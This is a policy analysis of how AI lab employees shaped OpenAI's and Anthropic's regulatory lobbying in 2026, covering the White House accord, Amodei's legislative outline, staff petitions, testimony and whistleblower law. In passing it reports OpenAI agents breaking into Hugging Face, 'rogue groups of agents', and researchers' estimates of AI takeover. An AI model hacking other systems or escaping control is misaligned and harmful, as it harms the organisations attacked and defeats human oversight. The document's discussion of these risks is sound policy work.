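President Trump rejected the executives' appeal on September 14. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that his administration had set up a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, but that its terms were unclear.

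On September 29, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The agreement is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company would monitor its models, set up a team to check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee this work.

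Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not a law, but Infobae reports that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or standard testing method.

This was less than the companies had publicly asked for three weeks earlier. It also did little for the petition's signers, because none of its four layers would let anyone slow the industry down. The government came closest to meeting the signers' request for international work with a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, also announced in September.

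The president opposed a binding law, so OpenAI and Anthropic had little chance of getting one, and their signatures don't prove that they had abandoned the idea. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI while the super PAC he had helped fund was still supporting candidates who opposed strict rules.

### Anthropic's outline for a law

Amodei returned to legislation on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) sets out what they would involve:

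1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before improving their models further.

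Unlike the laws Anthropic had supported earlier, the November outline could stop a company from building something dangerous. It is the largest change in what any of these companies has asked for since the petition, though Amodei called it an early outline and still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a more expensive step than publishing an essay.

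The table sets the companies' new requests and promises beside what staff had asked for.

| What staff asked for | The companies' position before the petition | New by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing automated AI research (the 2026 petition) | Anthropic wanted an option to pause; OpenAI wanted officials to monitor self-improvement | OpenAI: international standards for slowing or stopping. Anthropic: a possible 60- to 90-day wait between models |
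| Slower development now (Coxon, Julie Steele) | Neither company asked for it | Anthropic: slow down, but don't pause. OpenAI: willing to slow down with rivals |
| More openness about training and internal use (Jason Wolfe) | Both supported published safety plans and incident reports | Both: evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI: notice to organisations that models hack |
| Audits and a means of shutdown (the 2024 letter on SB 1047) | Both supported audits in Illinois | OpenAI: compulsory shutdown controls in California |

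Anthropic's outline included most of what some staff wanted for controlling the pace of AI, but not the halt that others wanted. It also fell short for Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who responded by promoting his own bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Staff, Hugging Face or politics?

Several of the new requests follow directly from the break-in. The duty to notify a hacked organisation fits almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The White House accord includes a request that companies make sure their models do not gain access to other systems in unintended ways. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The companies would have had good reason to propose such measures even if no employee had signed anything.

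The proposals to control the pace of development fit the petition better. But Anthropic had already asked in June, before the break-in or the petition, for an option to pause. Its later requests differed in being more specific, which the petition may have made easier by showing broad support across competing labs.

SpaceX and Meta help separate these causes. SpaceX had no prominent signers on the petition, but Musk backed Amodei's essay and xAI joined the accord. Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and had suggested in July 2026 that rivals review each other's models before release, so he did not need his employees to persuade him. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the petition, but Meta seems to have proposed nothing comparable to the requests from OpenAI and Anthropic.

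A company could support voluntary measures without visible pressure from its staff, and support from a prominent researcher did not guarantee that the company would ask for anything new. OpenAI and Anthropic made the most detailed proposals and had the most signatures. But they were already more sympathetic to safety rules than Meta, so the comparison can't show how much the signatures influenced the proposals.

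Public opinion added to the pressure from staff. In polls cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Amodei published his outline four weeks after the election, when legislators were deciding what to do about AI. The result may explain why he moved from stating general principles to proposing the contents of a law. It can't explain what the companies requested in September, unless they were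 already preparing for a hostile Congress.

Competition for researchers could let staff opinion influence company policy without any protest. Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies then take more interest in the practice. His account reflects well on Anthropic, and it is mostly about companies' practices rather than their lobbying. But an OpenAI investor similarly told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

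### The researchers' own account

Curi's October 2 report contains the most direct claim that staff changed OpenAI's lobbying. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move the company from opposing regulation, and the candidates who supported it, towards working with several states. She cites OpenAI's support for the Illinois law and its last-minute endorsement of a California bill on independent auditing.

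The people making this claim have an obvious reason to exaggerate their importance. But they say only that they helped, and their account fits what is known about the complaints to Lehane in May and Brockman's message to staff in June.

A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy". Curi reports that officials were frustrated because AI companies opposed proposals at some times and supported them at others. The complaint is some evidence that the researchers had influence, since the source had no reason to flatter them. But someone who wants lighter regulation may prefer blaming a few employees for a company's change of position to accepting that its executives sincerely hold the new one.

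A White House official disagreed, citing the accord and calling OpenAI "an incredible partner". OpenAI said it had "a lot of debate" internally, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. These explanations overlap, because researchers see the technology first.

Sources close to the companies also gave Curi a more ordinary explanation. They said that as political hostility grew and safety incidents attracted attention, executives concluded that some regulation was inevitable and tried to make it as favourable as possible. Lehane had described much the same reasoning to Politico in May, before the petition existed.

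Executives also showed that their tolerance had limits. The day before Curi's report, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics see the executives' appeals as a way to win public favour and control the rules. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators said the companies wanted to set the terms of their own safety checks. The reporter concluded that the companies had used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

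Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that attention had returned to existential risk at the expense of dangers that exist today, such as militaries already using AI systems to kill people. Her criticism also applies to the staff petition, which does not mention military AI. It is less convincing against OpenAI's September requests, which concerned hacking that had already happened and children who already use chatbots.

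David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* develops that charge. It predicts that only rich, established companies could afford to comply and questions the independence of the evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as one of the evaluators for $1 billion over five years.

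The objection about evaluators is serious, because a firm that earns that much from a client may hesitate to criticise it. The prediction about small companies depends on how legislators write the law. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded labs and to exempt start-ups. Under such a law, a speed limit would hold back the leading companies and give others time to catch up, so it would be odd for a leader to seek one to protect its position.

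In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and sees this as a reason for governments to set the pace and for Amodei to have less power over it.

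The planned share sales don't clearly favour one explanation. A company about to seek investors has reason to appear responsible, but also to avoid rules that would delay its products. According to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), Altman ruled out selling shares in 2026 and told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. If he had been issuing warnings to attract investors, he would have had little reason to postpone the sale, though he could have had other motives for waiting.

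Anthropic told the Associated Press in reply that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Neither reply disproves a commercial motive, but OpenAI's pause had a real cost, and Anthropic's support for regulation began long before its share sale.

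### What the lobbyists asked for

A company's public statements are a poor guide to its lobbying if its representatives ask for something different in private. OpenAI's federal filing for July to September is somewhat reassuring. The company lobbied on cybersecurity tests for frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). It contacted Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and State departments, among others.

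OpenAI's antitrust request is the most revealing because it addresses a practical obstacle to what staff wanted. Labs that want to slow down together fear that competition law forbids it, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the problem when he signed the petition. OpenAI was working on this obstacle even though Altman said publicly that companies need not wait for an exemption. But protection for sharing information might cover only warnings about dangerous behaviour or security flaws. Agreeing on a common speed of development would probably need broader permission, and the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for it.

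Anthropic's filing covered children's online safety, chip exports, electricity costs for data centers and the order renaming AI "superintelligence". These subjects show little about how hard Anthropic lobbied for slower development, and the filing period ended two months before Amodei published his outline for a law.

The two labs' spending on lobbying was already rising before the petition. Their combined total for April to June was about 24% higher than in the previous quarter, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) described it as a record. The total rose by another 15% in July to September, so spending did not rise faster after the petition. The companies also had new reasons to defend themselves, because the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both about safety incidents and privacy.

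Anthropic has also put more money into elections. Reuters reported that by October the company had given at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal pre-emption. That was double its February donation. The increase suggests that Anthropic's support for regulation went beyond its chief executive's essays, though the company had taken this position months before the petition.

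One legislator's account agrees with the companies' public positions. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Liccardo did not say whether the developers wanted weaker versions. No published account seems to show which amendments OpenAI or Anthropic sought in Congress that autumn.

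The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced on July 23, would be a good test. It would require safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, and, according to WLRN, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". In his September post, Lehane named four state bills but no federal one, and promised only to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, although the House had one more week of work before its election break.

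The bill is part of a broader package that would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. A lab could therefore support strong federal rules in public while its lobbyists concentrate on removing state ones. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican leading the effort, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The companies' lobbying reports for those months are not due until January 2027, and they will list the bill but not what either company wanted to change.

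## How can staff reach policymakers and the public?

Federal lobbying reports come out after the quarter they cover, too late for staff who want to change what their employer asks for. Employees have to object inside the company, speak publicly while still employed, or leave and speak as outsiders. Internal objections can reach executives before the company commits to a position, but outsiders rarely learn of them. Public statements reach far more people but usually come after the company has committed.

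| Route | Main audience | What it can achieve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the global affairs team | Policy staff and executives | A change before the company commits itself | Managers can ignore it |
| Taking a policy role | Executives | A hand in writing the position | Less time for research, and a duty to defend the result |
| Posting in a personal capacity | The public and journalists | Proof that staff disagree with the company | Risk to the employee's career |
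| Meeting legislators or their aides | A few officials | Better technical information | Officials may mistake the view for the company's |
| Signing a joint letter | Governments and the press | Evidence of how many people agree | Vague wording |
| Testifying after leaving | Legislators and the press | Specific requests on the record | Lost pay, and knowledge that goes out of date |

### Inside the company

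The simplest approach is to question the global affairs team. OpenAI's staff did this in the spring of 2026. They complained about the super PAC Leading the Future, and a public statement followed within weeks.

Staff can't question a position they haven't heard of, though. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill, which then leaked. According to the podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the bill would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary convinced a single court that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days.

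The draft would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, outside evaluations or incident reports. That would have undone most of the state laws Anthropic had publicly supported. An employee who had read only Dario Amodei's essays would not have expected this.

Wiblin argues that the secrecy made it very hard for anyone, inside or outside, to object. He urged Anthropic's employees to speak up once the text was out, though he understood why the company didn't want to give broad powers to an administration that had been hostile to it. After heavy criticism online, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite the language on state law. Nobody has reported whether staff objections contributed.

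Employees could ask to see drafts of the company's letters to officials and consultation responses before it sends them. Researchers could then check the technical claims. If a letter to a governor calls a safety test unworkable, the people who run such tests can say whether that is true. No lab seems to have published a rule that lets employees review these drafts. Executives would worry about leaks, and some consultations have short deadlines, but a lab could reduce both problems by choosing a few researchers to read drafts.

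While Google was negotiating with the Pentagon in 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures that Google could offer instead of allowing all lawful uses of its models. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls sending the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied, and Google signed the deal a few weeks later. Turner found out from a group chat. A researcher's draft amendment to a bill could likewise go unanswered until the legislature had voted.

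Moving into a policy role gives a researcher a more regular say. In July 2026, OpenAI created a small Strategic Futures team under Dean Ball, who came from outside the company. The team helps shape proposals for legislation on catastrophic risk and recursive self-improvement. In *That Untravell'd World*, the post announcing his job in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that the team would work closely with technical staff. Researchers who help the team may influence a proposal before the global affairs team has to defend it.

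Executives can disband such teams whenever they want. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and then a team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work). OpenAI disbanded that team when he left in October 2024, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*.

Researchers can also influence policy through their published work. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement when it endorsed the staff petition, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A company would find it awkward to lobby against its own evidence. But research takes months, and the policy team decides which findings to cite.

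### Joshua Achiam and the subpoenas

In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his company's treatment of its opponents. OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from non-profits that had criticised the company. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes a sheriff's deputy delivering a subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode as he sat down to dinner. Calvin said it asked for all his private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

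Calvin told his story on X on October 10. Achiam responded the same day in a personal capacity, writing that this "doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but he thought the company could have engaged productively on SB 53. He didn't want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to find out whether a competitor was working with Encode. Encode had already refused to hand over any documents and said it had heard nothing since. Achiam's criticism came eleven days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, too late to affect the bill. No published account seems to show that the criticism changed how OpenAI used subpoenas.

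In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam also worked closely with Chris Lehane on regulation while at OpenAI. In July, according to 莊 in *OpenAI再失一名元老*, he announced that he was leaving after nine years and gave no particular reason, except that he had been thinking about it for a long time.

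No public evidence connects the loss of his team with what he had written four months earlier. Colleagues could reasonably see the loss as either an ordinary reorganisation or a quiet punishment, and those who suspected punishment would be less likely to speak up.

### Speaking out while employed

Staff can post on social media without permission from a policy team, and a post can reach legislators within hours. The Irish Times reported that in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, senators as politically far apart as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations into AI, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency to regulate it. The posts got legislators' attention but did not specify which bill to pass, and the agency was Khanna's idea.

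A meeting is better suited to the details of a bill, because a legislator's aide can ask a researcher who has run similar tests whether a proposed one is feasible. Few such meetings become public. Transformer reported that one OpenAI employee welcomed the company's statement on Leading the Future as something to show congressional aides, which suggests that some employees were in contact with aides by June. Staff can also donate to sympathetic candidates, though they can't use a donation to explain what a bill should contain.

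Testifying against an employer while still working there would be much riskier, and there seems to be no prominent example from a frontier lab. But witnesses can quote what current employees have said publicly. When Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, who still worked there. Selsam had written that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage properly with the explanations his models gave him.

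Joint letters spread the risk of speaking out among many people. In the spring of 2026, about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed an internal letter asking Google to refuse classified military work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the company responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders.

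A letter meant for many signers has to leave things out, as the petition *Pacing the Frontier* did, but people can add comments under their own names. In his comment on the petition, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that labs should start designing tools for coordination without waiting for the government. Reuters named Encode as one of two non-profits that supported the petition. OpenAI also endorsed it, a year after subpoenaing Encode.

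### Organising in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, began publishing video interviews with current and former AI lab employees at frominside.ai. It had filmed 22 interviews and released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

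Nanda's comment on the petition had been much calmer, so a long interview can bring out fears that a petition leaves out. His figure is not unusual. In a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the median answer to a question about extinction or similarly permanent damage was 10% and the average was 18%. There were 1,489 answers, but only about a tenth of the people contacted took part.

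Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented, so the videos are not a survey. Only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. They propose no common solution, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* points out, so a legislator who watched the videos would learn more about the danger than about what to do.

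Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead OpenAI's economic research team, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition seeks stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", The Irish Times reported.

Holding a company to its own promises is more manageable than persuading Congress, because the promises provide a standard to judge it by and employees are well placed to notice when it breaks them. But the coalition can't force a company to keep its word, and there seems to be no published account of how many members the coalition has or what it has achieved.

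Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise over military contracts, according to Fortune. A union gives staff an organisation that outlasts any one dispute, but a company can agree to negotiate over pay and still refuse to discuss its lobbying.

### Testimony by former staff

In September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders gave the senators information that an outside expert could not have given them. He said that for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models.

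On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo asked Hawley's subcommittee for much more transparency, one of his two main requests (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He complained that OpenAI had let the evaluator METR investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue groups of agents, and had given it six days on site.

He also wanted the labs to use less of their computing power for automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The freed computing power could go to customers and safety research.

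Few employees have given legislators a number they could write into a law. Such a number would be hard to enforce, because a company could relabel some of its research as safety work. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, which may be why he relied on Selsam to describe what the company was like by then.

Five days later, the New York City Council heard from former staff and company representatives at the same hearing. Coxon came at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, a step it rarely takes with witnesses.

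Menin asked the companies how likely the worst case was. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied "I don't know" and said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three, and Coxon thought people were more likely than not to lose control. Nobody can test these guesses yet. The council probably learned more from Coxon's account of work at the labs, where he said AI now writes most of the code and people no longer check it very carefully.

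The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Its members also asked Dwyer about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, and she said she had not been involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until there was independent oversight.

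### Whose view is it?

The council could easily tell that Dwyer spoke for OpenAI and Coxon for himself, but other cases are less clear. In backing Coxon, Hubinger wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. "We" might have meant Anthropic, its safety researchers or the whole field.

It helps if staff state clearly that they are speaking only for themselves. Paul Christiano warned of an AI takeover in a series of lectures in November 2026. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) stated that he spoke only for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation, on whose board he sits. He is also on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, so his opinion matters to anyone trying to predict what the company will do, even though it is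 not the company's position.

Ball is a harder case because he helps write OpenAI's policy and also publishes his own newsletter. He has said that nobody at the company approves the newsletter in advance or controls its content. A legislator can ask other employees whether their company approves or controls what they say, and whether they have authority to commit it to anything. The legislator can then ask the company for its written position on the bill under discussion. If that position differs from the employee's, the employee may be right about the technology, but the written position is the better guide to what the company's lobbyists will say.

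Policymakers and the public also have reason to ask what a witness stands to gain or lose. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers of frominside.ai to be suspicious of what she says because a lab pays her. People who leave can still have a financial interest. Coxon, for example, still owns shares in OpenAI.

### Should they stay or leave?

Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks. Mishkin has left OpenAI, but she encouraged those who remain at AI companies to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Wiblin, who thinks companies fear losing talented people, wants employees to object loudly from inside, and sometimes to resign and speak publicly.

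Hassabis has made a similar argument about executives. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but he later decided it was more useful to have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up.

Others found that staying achieved too little. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee in Palisade's videos, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, after the Pentagon deal. He replies "What steering?" to colleagues who say they are steering the company in a better direction.

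Employees known for caring about safety make a company look more responsible. Turner's deeper worry is that if they stay after it crosses a line they publicly promised to defend, everyone who deals with them will learn that they won't act, and will trust their next promise less. A legislator reassured by such researchers' presence at a lab would then overestimate how much they can restrain it.

Turner's evidence comes mainly from one contract at one company, and he accepts that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. OpenAI's staff got more by staying, including the company's public break with Leading the Future. But they asked for much less than Turner did, and OpenAI did not give up a large contract to satisfy them.

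Turner thought Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the deal by himself. Dean had been the company's 30th employee, and in 2018 he had pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner persuaded him to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic, then met him for lunch, hoping he would threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. Google did sign, and Turner believes Dean never made the threat, because Turner would have expected it to win at least some binding limits. In an August update to his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner welcomed Dean's departure from Google but noted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon.

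## What can staff lawfully say, and what do they risk?

An employee of a US lab usually breaks no law or contract by telling a senator that AI might kill everyone. But the employer can often fire them for it, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. California, however, forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, a rule that may protect an opinion about a bill.

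Sharing a company's secrets is riskier. Staff promise in their contracts to keep this information confidential, and an employer can sue as well as dismiss someone who breaks that promise. Whistleblower law overrides the promise in some cases, mostly when an employee tells the authorities that the company has broken the law.

Most public warnings by staff have been opinions. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, he revealed no secret and accused nobody of a crime. An employee with evidence that a lawful project is dangerous is in a weaker position, because the evidence is confidential and there is no crime to report. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained about this weaker position.

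Federal law still does not clearly protect private-sector workers who warn of a danger that involves no lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that government employees may report that the public faces a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken a law. The federal rules for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing instead. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

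### Contracts and stock

A confidentiality agreement covers a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if all of it is true and already public. Employees who leave early lose their unvested stock, which makes both easier to enforce.

In 2024, employees leaving OpenAI could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned, under the company's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in vested shares when he left, and he risked losing them by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that leaks about the company's "aggressive tactics against former employees" followed in May.

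OpenAI backed down, saying it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released most former employees from the clause. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for this and say the law offered little protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then wrote to Sam Altman about the alleged use of illegally restrictive agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

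### What the labs allow now

Curi describes the labs' current policies on posting as "largely freewheeling". On X, top researchers promote their own work, insult rivals and argue about the AI race. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Zvi quotes the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* because OpenAI dismissed Korbak soon afterwards.

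OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Such a promise is useful, but a company can usually change its own policy. Employees' freedom to post also depends partly on researchers staying scarce.

The rules on working with outside safety groups are less clear. After their dismissal, Korbak and two colleagues asked OpenAI to write the rules down so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

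### Whistleblower law

The table compares the main rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's matter most.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of any law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, public bodies holding an inquiry | Lawsuit; state fine of up to $10,000 |
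| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, a federal authority, managers, some colleagues | Lawsuit for damages, court orders and legal fees |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same group | The same danger, or a violation of the act | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency | None of its own |
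| Illinois's general law | All employees | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Government agencies, supervisors, board members | Lawsuit |
| New York's general law | Employees and some contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies, including members of Congress | Lawsuit |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in limited cases | Set by each country |
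| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, violations and neglected dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement and double back pay |

California's SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or to ignore their own published safety plans. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report such conduct to the government as a violation of law. Before SB 53, whistleblowers often had no violation to report when a lab broke a voluntary safety promise.

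Only "covered" employees may report a danger when no one has broken the law. The term might include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who assess catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to an official California State Assembly analysis, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A critic of the final text said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats.

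The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out, however many people it harmed. An employee would have to estimate the harm from an incident that hasn't happened before knowing whether it was safe to speak.

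The National Law Review notes that companies may not enforce any contract that prevents a protected disclosure. A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, since it is less than 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

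Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers internally and anonymously. They must send the employee monthly updates and report to the board every quarter. But the law doesn't stop a company from trying to identify the employee, which may be easy on a small safety team.

**Illinois.** The anonymous reporting process in SB 315 is much the same as California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as going further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Employees can also use a state hotline, and developers must tell covered staff about their rights.

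The act's weakness is enforcement. Its fines don't cover retaliation, and it creates no new right to sue, so an employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 also tries to exempt employees' reports from public records requests, but it cites section 30 of the act, apparently by mistake, when the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

Illinois's general whistleblower act is broader than SB 315. It covers every employee who believes in good faith that a company's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois is another exception. Few frontier researchers are likely to work in Illinois, though.

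New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but the state's general labour law provides much of the missing protection. LawAI notes that this law can cover warnings about a serious danger to even one person, so a researcher in a lab's New York office may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco. Employees must try to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body, unless the danger is imminent or another exception applies.

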